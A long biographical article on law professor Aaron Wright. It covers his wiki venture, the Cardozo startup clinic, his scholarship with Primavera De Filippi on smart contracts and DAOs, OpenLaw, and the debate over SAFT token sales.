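# Aaron Wright: law professor, blockchain lawyer and builder of decentralized organizations

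## Early career: wiki founder, practising lawyer and Cardozo teacher

Aaron Wright is an American lawyer and a professor at the Benjamin N. Cardozo School of Law, part of Yeshiva University in New York. The Org, a directory of company staff, lists him as on leave from the professorship. He also co-founded and runs Tribute Labs, a company that sets up investment groups run partly by software. Most of his work since 2014 concerns how the law should treat software that can hold and pay out money with nobody in charge of it.

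### Blockchains, smart contracts, autonomous code and DAOs

Suppose twenty baseball fans put in $500 each, $10,000 in all, to buy old baseball cards. Ordinarily one of them would open a bank account, and the other nineteen would have to trust that person and the bank.

Another way to keep the money is on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers store and no single operator can easily alter. When a fan sends in $500 of digital money, the computers check the payment against their own copies of the record, group it with other recent payments into a "block", and add the block to the end of the chain. Each block carries a short digital fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old payment would break the match with every later block, and the other computers would reject the altered copy. The protection has limits, and a university profile of Wright, YU News' *A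 Leader in the Technology Law Field Tackles a New Frontier*, describes such records as transparent and unhackable "at least theoretically".

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves assets when certain conditions hold. The fans could send their money to a program whose only rule is to pay the seller of a card once eleven of the twenty members have voted to buy it, so no treasurer has to sign for the payment. Despite the name, a smart contract need not be a legal contract, and whether a court would enforce the bargain behind it is a separate question.

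The programmers of many smart contracts keep a key that can pause or rewrite them. A smart contract without such a key is autonomous code, which is software on a blockchain that runs without an operator and is hard for anyone to stop. A judge can normally order a club's treasurer to freeze its account, but the fans' club has no treasurer. Its program would keep counting votes and paying sellers for as long as the network ran, even if its programmer had died or a judge had ordered a halt.

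The fans and their program together form a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that pools money and makes decisions through smart contracts, usually by member vote. Many DAOs are less autonomous than the name suggests, because members often keep the power to change the code. The code also covers only the situations its programmer thought of. If the fans buy a stolen card, for example, the program doesn't determine which of them owes the true owner compensation.

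### ArmchairGM and Wikia

Wright came to these questions through programming and online communities. According to YU News, he was a self-described "working-class kid" from New Jersey who went to school in Boston and neighbouring Somerville and took programming jobs to pay the bills. He studied history and economics at Tufts University and earned his law degree from Cardozo in 2005. He was also editor-in-chief of the *Cardozo Law Review*, according to his biography at the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' association whose speakers mostly supply their own biographies.

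Wright's first venture after law school was ArmchairGM, a sports website he built with Dan Lewis, Robert Lefkowitz and David Pean, the site's developer. Lewis (2012), in *The Biggest News in the Wiki World in Years*, dates the founding to 2005. The site opened in early 2006, which is probably why YU News gives 2006 instead.

ArmchairGM was a sports wiki, a site whose readers write and edit the pages. It ran on MediaWiki, the free software behind Wikipedia, but the founders added features that Wikipedia lacked. Readers could post news, opinion or "locker room" chat alongside encyclopedia entries. They voted on articles to decide how much attention each one got, and marked each other's comments with a thumb up or down.

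The buyer was Wikia, now Fandom, a for-profit company that Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales and Angela Beesley had started in 2004 to host wikis on any subject. The sale almost certainly took place in 2006, not in 2007 as The Org has it. DMW Media's *Wikia Lands Investment from Amazon.com* (2006) reported on 8 December 2006 that Wikia had agreed to buy the site for more than $2 million. Three days later a Reuters story, Mail & Guardian's *Wikipedia founder remakes web-publishing economics* (2006), described ArmchairGM as a site Wikia had "recently acquired". Dunwoodie's *Wikia Launches Free Social Media Platform*, reported from the Le Web 3 conference in Paris, says that Wikia's chief executive, Gil Penchina, announced the purchase there. Lewis, one of the sellers, also gives 2006. The Org's date may reflect a formal closing in the new year, but that is a guess.

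Wikia wanted the software as much as it wanted the sports fans. Journalism.co.uk's report from the conference, Le Web 3, gave the software as the reason for the purchase. Wikia immediately used it for OpenServing, which offered website builders free hosting and let them keep all their advertising revenue in return for links to Wikia. Penchina admitted he had no idea how the company would make money from it. Several thousand people had applied by January 2007, but Wikia dropped the project about a year later without launching any of their sites.

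In early 2007 Wikia reused ArmchairGM's rating, blogging and editing tools in new sites on entertainment, politics and local news, as Journalism.co.uk reported in *Wikia launches three wiki magazines*. Wikia began publishing the tools' code in 2008, and volunteers took over its development. ArmchairGM itself faded out, and by early 2011 Wikia had absorbed its encyclopedia articles and blanked its old blog posts.

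Wright stayed on after the sale. According to his Federalist Society biography, he ran Wikia's New York office as both general counsel and vice president of product and business development. He combined legal and product work again later in his career. He also helped build the company's open-source search engine, Wikia Search, which opened to the public in January 2008 as a challenge to Google. Reviewers panned it, and Wikia closed it in March 2009.

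Wright now runs organizations that pool money, and people around him readily link this work to his earlier work on wikis. In the summary of The Slow Hunch's podcast episode *Aaron Wright (Co-founder & CEO of Tribute Labs)* (2025), the host describes Wright as having spent twenty years exploring how to harness the "collective knowledge, energy, and capital of online communities". The host's firm, USV, has invested in Tribute Labs. The summary also places Wright's early work "at Wikipedia", but his employer was Wikia, a separate company. Still, the description fits the order of events, since Wright went from ArmchairGM, where readers voted on articles, to DAOs, where members vote on what to do with their money.

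Wright's own explanation, in the YU News profile, is about ownership. He said a blockchain would "add a memory to the internet", meaning a common record of who owns what, and that without one "there are no property rights on the internet". Taken literally, the second claim is wrong, because copyright applies online and Wright had himself sold a website for a share of some $2 million. But the internet does lack a built-in register of ownership, and wikis show why that might matter. Wiki software records who wrote each sentence but gives the writers no stake in the site if its owners sell. A DAO can keep the list of members, their shares and the money in one place.

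The comparison doesn't hold for mistakes, because any reader can undo a bad edit on a wiki in seconds, while a payment from a smart contract is usually final. Bad edits are so easy to undo that a wiki can let strangers in. A community that moves from pooling articles to pooling capital has to decide beforehand who may join, who may vote and what happens when the code goes wrong, and those decisions require lawyers as well as programmers.

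### Clerkship and law firms

The dates given for Wright's next few jobs conflict. The Org lists him at Wikia until 2009, but also lists a 2008 clerkship with Judge William J. Martini of the federal district court in New Jersey. It says he joined the New York law firm Patterson Belknap Webb & Tyler in 2009. Federal clerks, who research cases and draft opinions for a judge, generally may not practise law for anyone else, so Wright is unlikely to have been Wikia's general counsel while clerking for Martini.

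Wright probably left Wikia in 2008, clerked for Martini for a year and joined Patterson Belknap in 2009. Clerkships commonly start in late summer and last a year, so this order fits most of the evidence if The Org's end date for Wikia is off by a few months. The Federalist Society biography lists the same jobs without dates, so it doesn't confirm the order.

Wright worked as an associate, a salaried lawyer below partner, first at Patterson Belknap and then, from 2013 to 2014, in the content, media and entertainment practice of Jenner & Block. By then he had dealt with technology law as a founder, in-house counsel and outside adviser.

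### The Tech Startup Clinic

Cardozo was looking for roughly that mixture in August 2013, when it advertised for a full-time clinical professor to "design and direct" a new Tech Startup Clinic (UNC Center for Media Law and Policy, *Director of Tech Startup Clinic*, 2013). The Org dates Wright's Cardozo post from 2014. YU News calls him the clinic's founder, which is fair, though the school had decided to have a clinic before it chose someone to build it.

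A law school clinic lets students do legal work for real clients under a professor's supervision. This one was transactional, meaning that its students set up companies and drafted agreements instead of taking cases to court, as many clinics do. The National Jurist's *Cardozo revamps curriculum, greater focus on practical skills* reported the launch together with curriculum changes that took effect in May 2014, including a requirement that students earn at least six credits of practical training through clinics, outside placements or simulations. The clinic most likely opened in 2014 and was running by April 2015, when New York's attorney general announced a partnership with it.

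The clinic gave free legal help to young technology companies in New York City. An information sheet from Cardozo School of Law (2019), which lists Wright as the contact, explains why. New York's technology industry had grown quickly for a decade, but the supply of cheap legal help had not kept up. Promising companies either spent scarce early money on lawyers or went without and ran into problems they could easily have avoided.

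It is worth spelling out what such traps look like, because students spent much of their time on them:

- Founders who never form a company may have to pay its debts out of their own pockets. Students advised on which kind of legal entity to set up.
- A freelance programmer who has signed nothing may still own the code at the heart of the product. Students worked on intellectual property and drafted contracts.
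- Founders who raise money or hire staff on vague terms invite disputes later. Students advised on funding, and on the agreements that govern a company's relations with its employees.

Students dealt directly with founders, wrote legal memoranda and worked on policy questions. Afterwards, the clinic helped them find placements with the in-house legal teams of New York startups.

Wright described the problem in similar terms in *New York's attorney general and law clinics aid entrepreneurs* (ABA Journal, January 2016). Many founders, he said, "decide to forgo legal advice until it's too late", or turn to online form services or cheap lawyers with no startup experience. The article follows one client, Mickey Costa, whose company AtlasCard was preparing a debit card backed by bitcoin. Costa found that another startup was using the same name. It had raised ten times as much money as AtlasCard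 and spent tens of thousands of dollars on brand consultants, and Costa could not afford to go to court. The clinic helped draft a letter, and the other company changed its name.

Costa rated the students' memos above work he had paid leading city firms to do. A lawyer at Betterment, an automated investing service, told the magazine that Wright's time at a startup helped him understand the business. Two satisfied people in a friendly article are thin evidence of how the clinic did overall, and no count of its clients or record of how they fared is available. The AtlasCard case does at least show that a single well-aimed letter could be valuable to a company with no legal budget.

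The partnership with the attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, connected the clinic with government officials. Legal Newsline's *New York to help tech start-ups, government entities assist each other* lists the other members as New York City's chief lawyer, Zachary Carter, a clinic at Brooklyn Law School and a research centre at Fordham University. Startups would get help with regulations from the officials who applied them, and the officials would learn which rules were out of date. Schneiderman stressed this benefit to officials in the Associated Press's (2015) coverage of the announcement. Cardozo also ran a patent project with the clinic, using money from Google. The project aimed to increase the number of patents that went to women, people of color and underprivileged inventors, according to Cardozo School of Law.

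The clinic has continued since Wright stopped directing it. In a job notice titled *Clinical Professor*, Yeshiva University sought a full-time faculty member to direct it from July 2024.

Costa's bitcoin card fit the clinic's work, which by early 2016 included helping startups with virtual currencies and open-source software. Wright already had firsthand experience with virtual currencies. A colleague recalls in Early Days of Ethereum's *Aaron Wright* that in 2014, while practising law and teaching at Cardozo, Wright joined a small research group with Vitalik Buterin, the programmer behind a new blockchain, Ethereum.

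## Ethereum, Primavera De Filippi and the writing on autonomous code, 2014 to 2018

In 2014, Wright joined the Cryptocurrency Research Group, whose other members were Buterin and Kieren James-Lubin. James-Lubin later co-founded the software company BlockApps and talked about that period in the first episode of a video series he made with Wong and Hormuzdiar.

Ethereum was still mostly a plan when Buterin presented it in Miami on 26 January 2014. Bitcoin's blockchain recorded little besides payments, and he wanted one that could run any program. His examples included crop insurance, gambling without a bookmaker, and DAOs, according to Hackcurio's *decentralized apps plus the skynet armageddon*.

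Wright handled legal work. In a conversation quoted in Early Days of Ethereum, James-Lubin recalled that Wright came to the project's early office in Times Square and "helped structure everything", so that more than the technology would be robust. James-Lubin was a friend speaking from memory nine years later, and did not specify which companies or documents Wright worked on.

On 22 July 2014 Ethereum began selling its own currency, ether, about a year before the network opened. The sale took in more than 25,000 bitcoin, then worth about $15 million, in less than two weeks, according to *Ethereum*, an article by De Filippi and Mauro (2014) in the journal *Internet Policy Review*. This was a token sale, which raises money by selling digital units recorded on a blockchain. It created work for a lawyer, because anyone running a token sale has to ask whether the law treats the units like company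 shares, which a business generally can't sell to the public without registering them or finding an exemption. It is unclear whether Wright advised on the sale itself.

### "Freenet or Skynet?"

Primavera De Filippi, first author of that article, came to Ethereum as a researcher. In 2014 she was a postdoctoral researcher at CNRS, France's national research organisation, and a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society, now the Berkman Klein Center. International Business Times' *Ethereum and the paradox of decentralised governance* (2017) describes her as a lawyer who taught herself computer science.

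On 15 April 2014 De Filippi gave a lunchtime talk titled "Ethereum: Freenet or Skynet?" at the Berkman Center. An essay with the same title followed on 20 November, according to the reading list *Legal Resources for DAOs & Crypto*. Freenet is a file-sharing network designed to resist censorship, and Skynet is the military computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Buterin had made the Skynet comparison himself, ending the Miami presentation with "And perhaps maybe even Skynet."

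In the abstract of the talk, De Filippi (2014) described programs that charge for a service and use the income to buy the bandwidth and computing power they run on. Once launched, such a program would "no longer need (nor heed)" its creators.

Suppose a program of this kind rents out file storage and loses a customer's only copy of a manuscript. De Filippi called the customer's situation "legal limbo", and in her slides she went through the possible defendants. The programmers may be anonymous, and in any case they no longer control the program. Its other users may have acted in good faith. The program has money, but no court officer can seize that money.

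De Filippi found a similar problem in contract law. A court can set aside a contract if one side exploited the other's ignorance or signed up someone incapable of agreeing. A smart contract makes the payment regardless, and the victim has to try to recover the money afterwards. She contrasted law, which people enforce imperfectly and after the event, with code, which applies automatically and in advance. One slide carried the slogan "Code your own utopia", and a later slide repeated it with "dys" added.

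In Eris Industries' *etherum visits harvard* (2014), a listener from a blockchain startup thought much of the discussion had missed the point. The listener objected to the term "self-enforcing" because a smart contract controls only what is on the blockchain. It can record that a house has a new owner, but it can't evict the previous one. The listener preferred "self-administering" and advised that clients who might need a court should write a normal contract and attach the smart contract to it.

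There seems to be no public account of how Wright and De Filippi met. They most likely met through the small circle around Ethereum. The Eris Industries listener had first noticed De Filippi in Ethereum's Skype group a couple of weeks before the talk, and Wright was working with Buterin the same year. De Filippi's April slides also use "lex cryptographica" as a name for decentralized law, and almost the same phrase appeared eleven months later in the title of her first major paper with Wright. The name therefore probably came from her, though the dates don't show who contributed which argument.

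### The 2015 paper

In *Decentralized Blockchain Technology and the Rise of Lex Cryptographia*, Wright and De Filippi (2015) began with the middleman, whom they called one of society's most important "regulatory actors". For example, a government that wants to close an online casino generally tells banks to refuse the payments, or tells the website's host to take the site down, rather than chasing every gambler. These middlemen usually comply because they have offices and bank accounts.

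Now suppose the casino is autonomous code, a smart contract whose programmers kept no key. Gamblers send their bets to the program, which holds the money and pays the winners, so no bank or hosting company is involved. The program keeps running, and the government has no obvious person to give its order to.

Wright and De Filippi called this kind of order lex cryptographia, which they defined as "rules administered through self-executing smart contracts and decentralized (autonomous) organizations". They predicted that if blockchains spread, government agencies and large corporations could lose the ability to control people's activities "through existing means". The prediction covered only existing means, and they were asking lawyers to look for new means of regulation.

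In BREAKER's *The Authors of "Blockchain and the Law" Want You to Rethink the Internet* (2018), Wright described lex cryptographia as "creating order without law", with software supplying the rules that officials would otherwise administer. De Filippi said in the same article that code already regulates what people do on ordinary websites, but a government can put pressure on the company that runs the site. Without that company, she said, regulation by code becomes much stronger because outsiders can't easily influence it.

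The name *lex cryptographia* follows two earlier Latin terms. The legal scholar John Danaher explained their history in *Blockchains and the Emergence of a Lex Cryptographia* (2016), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. Medieval merchants traded across many small states, and no single ruler's law covered a whole journey, so they developed customary rules known as the *lex mercatoria*. Local legal systems later began to recognise these rules. Early internet users relied heavily on private agreements, and the rules that grew out of these became known as *lex informatica*, though national laws eventually caught up.

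Both precedents suggest that code will not escape the state's reach entirely. Danaher expected "another uneasy relationship" between private rules and public law. He also reported that Wright and De Filippi had themselves identified some parties that governments could still pressure, including internet providers, software developers and hardware manufacturers.

Danaher's own summary of the worries about lex cryptographia was that few people can program a smart contract, so everyone else would have to rely on those who can. In the baseball card club, for instance, a member who can't read the program has to trust its author much as the member would have trusted a treasurer. De Filippi gave a partial answer in the BREAKER interview, where she said that systems that are hard to regulate from outside need built-in ways of governing themselves, so that they can change and comply with ethical norms.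 Such a system might let the members vote to replace a bad program, but it would not help them notice that the program was bad.

The paper has had many readers for a 58-page law article, with nearly 35,000 downloads from SSRN, an online research library.

### The 2018 book and the levers governments keep

De Filippi and Wright expanded the argument into a book, *Blockchain and the Law* (Harvard University Press, 2018). They covered payments, financial markets, public records and internet-connected machines, and gave helpful and harmful uses for each. A smart contract could pay an insurance claim as soon as an outside data source reported an earthquake, but it could also pay a killer once the victim's death appeared in the *New York Times*. Roberts (2018) highlighted the latter example in *The Law of Blockchain*, written for *Fortune*.

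Wright told BREAKER that the murder example drew on work by computer scientists at the University of Maryland and other American universities. He said criminals find it hard to cooperate because they can't ask a court to enforce their agreements. A program that reliably pays whoever commits the crime would make cooperation easier.

The book's main addition to the paper was a much fuller account of what governments could do about such programs. Quintais, Bodó and colleagues (2019), in *Blockchain and the Law: A Critical Evaluation*, a long review from the University of Amsterdam, list the options. In the case of the casino, they would work roughly like this:

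- **Users.** The government could fine gamblers it identifies, though many use pseudonyms.
- **Internet providers.** They could block traffic to and from the blockchain, at the cost of cutting off its lawful users too.
- **Exchanges.** These companies swap digital money for dollars or euros. They could refuse customers whose money came from the casino.
- **Programmers and hardware manufacturers.** The law could require them to build in a way to switch a program off, which does little about programs already running.
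- **Markets.** A government could buy or sell the currency that gamblers need, to make the service dearer or cheaper.
- **Social norms.** Officials could try to persuade the community that maintains the blockchain. In 2016, after an attacker drained an investment fund called The DAO, most of Ethereum's community adopted new software that returned the money.

The government could also regulate miners, the people and companies whose computers gather new transactions into blocks. Miners earn newly issued currency and fees for this. Wright told BREAKER that they resemble internet providers because they process transactions whatever their purpose. Mining on Bitcoin and Ethereum had become more concentrated over the previous couple of years, he said, so miners had become "an identifiable intermediary". De Filippi said a government with control over local miners could have them ignore a particular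 smart contract or favour applications it liked.

#### Example – A government orders miners to ignore a casino

A government tells the miners in its territory to leave out every transaction addressed to the casino's program. These miners produce 60% of all blocks. A gambler places a bet, which then waits for a miner to put it in a block.

Each new block has a 40% chance of coming from a miner outside the government's reach, so the bet takes 2.5 blocks on average to be recorded (1 divided by 0.4). Without the order, it would be recorded in the next block. Ethereum added a block roughly every 15 seconds in 2018, so the order would delay the bet by a little over 20 seconds, which would hardly affect the casino.

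The government then also orders its miners not to build on any block that contains a bet. The other 40% can keep adding such blocks, but the majority's version of the chain grows faster. Under the mining rules, the network's computers accept the version with the most computing work behind it. Blocks containing bets therefore eventually drop out of the record, and nobody can use the casino even though its code is unchanged.

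The second instruction needs a majority of the world's mining power, which one government may not control. Gamblers could also send their bets through another smart contract, and miners would then have to run each transaction to find out where it led. In 2022, Ethereum replaced its miners with validators, who deposit ether for the right to add blocks. Governments could give validators similar orders.

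### What the reviewers disputed

Quintais and colleagues thought this part of the book weakened the rest. They argued that if governments have so many ways to regulate blockchains, the earlier claim that blockchains are difficult or even impossible to regulate looks doubtful.

De Filippi and Wright did call the regulatory approaches in the book "incomplete solutions", as quoted in a 2018 review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. The casino example partly supports them, because an order that covers 60% of miners can do almost nothing or shut the program down, depending on how far the government goes. But the objection still counts against the benefits claimed for the technology, because a dissident can't rely on a payment system to be unstoppable if several governments together can stop a casino on it.

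The Amsterdam reviewers also criticised the book for confining economic incentives to a single footnote. They pointed out that blockchains make cheating expensive rather than impossible, and the same reasoning applies to miners. A miner who stands to lose more in fines than the casino pays in fees will probably obey the order. Wright's remark to BREAKER that miners care only about rewards and fees is consistent with this reasoning, but it does not show when the orders would work.

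They also complained that the book dealt almost entirely with American law and did not mention Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people ask for the deletion of their personal data in some circumstances. That right is hard to honour on a record that nobody can easily alter. Wright raised the regulation with BREAKER a few months after the book appeared, saying that a technology which doesn't allow the removal of stored data would "present some new challenges", but he did not say how he would resolve them.

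The Cato Institute's review criticized De Filippi and Wright for concluding that the best way to regulate a system based on code "is through code itself" without explaining whether regulators know enough to write any. According to Quintais and colleagues, the book does offer ways around this: a government could require developers to include certain functions, or it could set up a procedure for certifying code. Officials wouldn't have to write the program under either approach, but someone in government would still have to understand it.

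Other reviewers were warmer. Roberts called the book "fine, deeply-researched" and expected it to appear on law school reading lists for years, while noting that it contained little case law. Judges were only beginning to see disputes about blockchains in 2018, so there were few cases to cite.

### The company that owns itself

The book's most speculative chapters concern organizations without people in charge. In them, De Filippi and Wright used "decentralized autonomous organization" (DAO) more narrowly than most people do, to mean an organization that code and AI run without human managers. They called a group whose members vote through smart contracts a "decentralized organization".

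One source for the idea was the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, who in the 1980s imagined a company that buys back all its own shares, so that it has no outside owner. The company then replaces its managers with computers, which leaves no people in it. Dan-Cohen used the story to ask what it means for the law to treat a company as a person. A blockchain makes the scenario slightly less fanciful, because a program can hold money without a bank or a director.

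As an artist, De Filippi had already made something similar, a mechanical sculpture of a plant called a "plantoid". It accepts tips in digital money and, when it has collected enough, pays an artist to build another. Quintais and colleagues objected that the book's plantoid example was more informative about art than about commerce. The plantoid is also less independent than it looks, since people still have to tip it and build its successors.

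De Filippi and Wright also saw a risk in such organizations. A DAO with no managers to pay or to cheat its shareholders might outcompete ordinary firms, they wrote, and leave people "collectively worse off". They considered making autonomous machines legal persons, so that the machines could owe compensation. The Amsterdam reviewers noted that a court that holds a program liable may still be unable to take its money, a problem De Filippi had raised in her 2014 talk. De Filippi and Wright also warned in the book that an AI-driven machine could keep running and nobody could stop it, unless its programmers had included a way to do so.

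BREAKER asked about Dan-Cohen's company and whether people would soon work for machines. The published interview includes only De Filippi's answer, which may not reflect Wright's view. She said this was "almost already the case", since the software of companies such as Uber manages people's work. But she expected most organizations to automate only some of their procedures, with people making the decisions and a blockchain carrying them out. She found it "difficult to imagine" an organization that needed no human influence on its decisions.

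Her answer partly addresses another of the Amsterdam criticisms, that the book treats fully autonomous organizations as inevitable without discussing who would want to set one up. Wright's later projects closely resembled the arrangement she described, beginning with The LAO, an investment group whose members vote.

### Code inside ordinary contracts

De Filippi meanwhile continued to write about the limits of code. In *Blockchain technology as a regulatory technology*, De Filippi and Hassan (2017) argued that legal rules are hard to turn into programs because many of them are ambiguous and flexible. A landlord can program a smart contract to collect rent on the first of the month, but a duty to act "in good faith" is much harder to program because the parties want a judge to decide later what it required.

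In the book, De Filippi and Wright gave a practical answer they called a "hybrid agreement". The parties write an ordinary contract for the whole deal and use smart contracts only for the parts that work like a formula, such as the rent. If the tenant claims the flat is uninhabitable, a court can interpret the written contract. De Filippi and Wright thought American courts would enforce agreements that rely on smart contracts, as long as the parties intended to be legally bound.

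The Eris Industries listener had recommended something close to this to clients in 2014. It also gave Wright a product to build, because few lawyers could write the smart contract and few programmers could write the rest. By the time the book came out, he was already working on OpenLaw, software to join the two.

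## The Cardozo Blockchain Project and OpenLaw, 2017 to 2020

OpenLaw opened to the public at the end of July 2017. That year Melanie Leslie, Cardozo's dean, announced the Cardozo Blockchain Project, which Wright directed with Jeanne Schroeder, another Cardozo law professor. According to YU News, the project was meant to give students and lawyers "practical training" in blockchains and in drafting agreements that rely on smart contracts.

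Some of this work began before the project. *Unprecedented* (2018), a podcast from the publisher of *The American Lawyer*, dated Cardozo's blockchain initiatives to 2014 and noted that the school was teaching students to code smart contracts.

Cardozo also worked with ConsenSys, a Brooklyn company that builds Ethereum software, on two sample agreements that ran on OpenLaw. One was a job offer letter that could pay an employee every minute instead of every two weeks, without a payroll company. The other was a token purchase contract that lawyers could adapt to any asset on a blockchain, according to The Legal Tech Lab's *The Latest News*.

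### How OpenLaw works

Wright founded OpenLaw with David Roon, a programmer based in Zurich, with support from ConsenSys. Artificial Lawyer's *OpenLaw Launches New Smart Contract Platform on Ethereum* (2017) quoted the team's claim to be the first to "comprehensively stitch together" ordinary agreements and smart contracts. The claim is hard to check because two other companies, Agrello and Clause, announced smart contract ventures the same month.

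To use OpenLaw, a lawyer takes an ordinary agreement and puts double square brackets around anything that changes from deal to deal, such as a name or a price. OpenLaw turns each marked item into a question on a form. The lawyer can also make a clause conditional so that, for example, a sentence about payment in ether appears only if someone answers yes to a question about it. *Markup Language*, OpenLaw's manual, explains the notation.

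The parties then fill in the form. *OpenLaw* (Wright and Roon, 2018) described sending the other side an agreement with key terms left open and a menu of acceptable answers, so the two sides would email fewer drafts. Most of that convenience comes from the forms and templates, which lawyers could already get without a blockchain.

Each party signs by following a link in an email and clicking a button. The software records the signature in the agreement and on Ethereum. According to OpenLaw's FAQ, it also keeps a digital fingerprint of the template together with the parties' answers. This should help if the parties later disagree about which version they signed.

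Once everyone has signed, OpenLaw sends the amount and the recipient's address to a smart contract named in the agreement, and the smart contract makes the payment. The lawyer can set up a single payment or a recurring one.

#### Example – A programmer paid by the minute

The figures in this illustration are invented, but the design follows a sample agreement in OpenLaw's manual.

A startup hires a programmer for one eight-hour day at 0.005 ether a minute. At $200 an ether, roughly the price in October 2018, the programmer earns $1 a minute, or $60 an hour. The startup's lawyer enters the rate, the programmer's Ethereum address, and the times of the first and last payments, 9:00 and 16:59.

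That makes 480 payments (8 × 60) totaling 2.4 ether (480 × 0.005), worth $480. The startup deposits 2.4 ether in the smart contract, and both sides sign. At 9:00 OpenLaw sends its first message and the smart contract pays 0.005 ether. By noon the programmer has received 180 payments totaling 0.9 ether.

If the lawyer had typed 0.05 instead of 0.005, the smart contract would have paid ten times the intended rate and run out of money after 48 minutes. If the programmer had left then, the startup would have paid for a full day and received less than an hour of work.

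Paying by the minute would also have strained the network. Wright (2018), in *Blockchain's Opportunities and Risks*, put Ethereum's traffic at roughly 800,000 transactions a day. About 1,670 people paid on the programmer's terms would have generated that many on their own.

### Where the method fails

Nothing in the example checks whether the programmer did any work. In his October 2018 slides, *Blockchains, Smart Contracts, and OpenLaw*, Wright acknowledged that smart contracts can't represent every promise, particularly promises "that are not objectively verifiable". A promise to write good code is one of these. OpenLaw offered components for holding money in escrow and naming an arbitrator, which would let a person judge the work before the programmer got paid, but the payment would then no longer be automatic.

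According to Wright's slides, users could halt a smart contract, so the startup could stop mistaken payments if it noticed the error in time. To recover money already paid, it would still have to ask for it back or sue. The lawyer could have reduced the risk with a rule that rejected any rate above, say, 0.01 ether, but that rule wouldn't catch a valid address that belonged to a stranger.

If the startup did sue, the written agreement might not help it much. OpenLaw uses the same form answer to fill in the sentence about pay and the instruction to the smart contract, so the typing error appears in both. The startup would need other evidence, such as emails, to show what the parties had really agreed.

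The text is more useful when the smart contract has a bug. Law360's *Avoiding Smart Contract Conflicts Despite Ambiguity* (2020) makes this point about the attack on The DAO, which took more than $60 million. The fund's code defined its investors' rights and allowed the transfer, so the transfer was theft only if some contract outside the code forbade it. An OpenLaw agreement provides such a contract. But the sample agreement in the manual also incorporates the smart contract by reference, so a judge would have to decide whether the prose or the code prevails.

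The same sample contains a mistake that illustrates the difficulty. In its opening lines, Party B wants Party A's programming services and Party A wants ether for them, but a few lines later Party A agrees to pay Party B. A lawyer would spot the contradiction and a judge could probably resolve it, but the smart contract would pay whichever address was on the form.

OpenLaw was also less autonomous than the casino that no government could easily close. In the sample, the smart contract holds the money but doesn't schedule the payments. An OpenLaw account sends a message when each payment is due, unless the parties give that job to another account. If OpenLaw closed, the payments would stop, and a court could also order OpenLaw to stop them. This was probably deliberate, since Wright's slides listed autonomous smart contracts as a commercial risk. But it restored the kind of middleman that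 Wright and De Filippi had expected blockchains to remove.

In his slides, Wright named privacy as another weakness. Anyone who knew which Ethereum address was the programmer's could see the wage payments. OpenLaw offered private versions of its site that hid documents from the public, but these would not have hidden payments on Ethereum's public network.

Some established companies tried the software. Consensys announced a tool, built on OpenLaw with the law firm Latham & Watkins, for drafting convertible notes (loans to startups that can later turn into shares). In October 2019 Thomson Reuters demonstrated OpenLaw working with its own drafting software, Contract Express, and called the result a proof of concept. These are companies' announcements of their own products, and there are no public figures for how many agreements people signed with OpenLaw or how many of those moved money.

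### The SAFT report

As with every token sale, the token contract Cardozo had built raised the question of whether the tokens were securities, like company shares, and so regulated by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). To decide whether something unusual is a security, courts often use a test from *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.*, a 1946 case about orange groves. Under that test, something is a security if people put money into a common enterprise expecting profits from someone else's efforts.

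Many founders wanted to sell tokens before the network that would use them existed. *The SAFT Project* (Batiz-Benet, Clayburgh and Santori, 2017), a white paper from the law firm Cooley and the software company Protocol Labs, proposed a way to do this. Under a Simple Agreement for Future Tokens (SAFT), wealthy or institutional investors pay now for tokens they will receive later. Everyone accepts that this agreement is a security, and the company sells it under an exemption from registration. The company uses the money to build the network and delivers the tokens once they work. The investors then resell them to the public. The white paper argues that by then the tokens are useful goods and probably not securities.

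Wright's Cardozo Blockchain Project replied seven weeks later with *Not So Fast* (2017), written with substantial input from nine named contributors. Its main objection was that courts judge the "economic realities" of a deal and would not be swayed by its division into two steps. The standard SAFT required buyers to declare that they did not intend to use the tokens and were buying "purely to realize profits". Those declarations would make it hard for a company to persuade a judge that its tokens were consumer goods.

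The two sides also disagreed about timing. The white paper relied on cases in which buyers of gold, silver and sugar hoped to profit from world prices, and courts found that no security was involved. The Cardozo Blockchain Project answered that gold is much the same whoever sells it, whereas a token's value often depends on the seller continuing to improve the network. In a 1996 case about life insurance policies, one federal appeals court had given less weight to work done before a sale, but another court rejected that reasoning in 2005.

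Another worry was that investors would care more about a quick sale than a working product. Suppose an investor pays 50 cents for a token that the public later buys at $1. The investor can sell at 75 cents and still make a 50% profit, while the tokens of people who paid full price lose value.

The project did not claim that selling something before it exists is always a securities offering. Tesla had taken $1,000 deposits for more than 325,000 cars it had not yet delivered, and players had put over $160 million into an unfinished video game, *Star Citizen*. In both cases buyers took a risk, but they wanted a car or a game.

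Marco Santori, one of the SAFT's designers, welcomed the criticism. "We're over the moon to see the SAFT project work like this," he told CoinDesk (*Report Warns SAFT May Increase Legal Risk of Token Sales*).

A court took up the issue in 2020, when the SEC won an order blocking the messaging company Telegram from delivering tokens it had promised to 171 investors for $1.7 billion. The judge treated the investors' purchases and their expected resales to the public as parts of one scheme, much as the Cardozo Blockchain Project had warned a court might. Telegram abandoned its token project, returned $1.2 billion and paid an $18.5 million penalty, according to Terms.Law's *What Is a SAFT and Why It Matters*. Because Telegram never delivered the tokens, the case didn't settle how a court would treat tokens that people had already been using for years.

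### The token-sale paper

Wright set out what he wanted instead in *Blockchain-Based Token Sales, Initial Coin Offerings, and the Democratization of Public Capital*, a paper he wrote with Jonathan Rohr, a law professor at the University of Tennessee. They first posted it in October 2017, and the *Hastings Law Journal* published it in 2019, after Rohr's death. Rohr and Wright (2019) reported that token sales had grown from less than $100 million in 2016 to more than $6 billion in 2017. Counts varied, and Wright gave Congress a figure of about $4 billion for 2017.

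They argued that judging tokens case by case leaves honest sellers uncertain and encourages them to go abroad. Unlike an orange grove, a software project can move to Singapore, where regulators had signalled that they would not regulate many tokens.

This is in slight tension with the SAFT report, which had praised the same case-by-case test as "particularly well-suited for utility tokens", meaning tokens that people can spend on a service. The positions are compatible, because Rohr and Wright wanted to keep the test and have the SEC announce in advance what it would consider. They suggested asking whether the service really needs the token, how and to whom the seller advertised it, and how much the seller can influence its price. They would give less weight to whether the token already works when people buy it.

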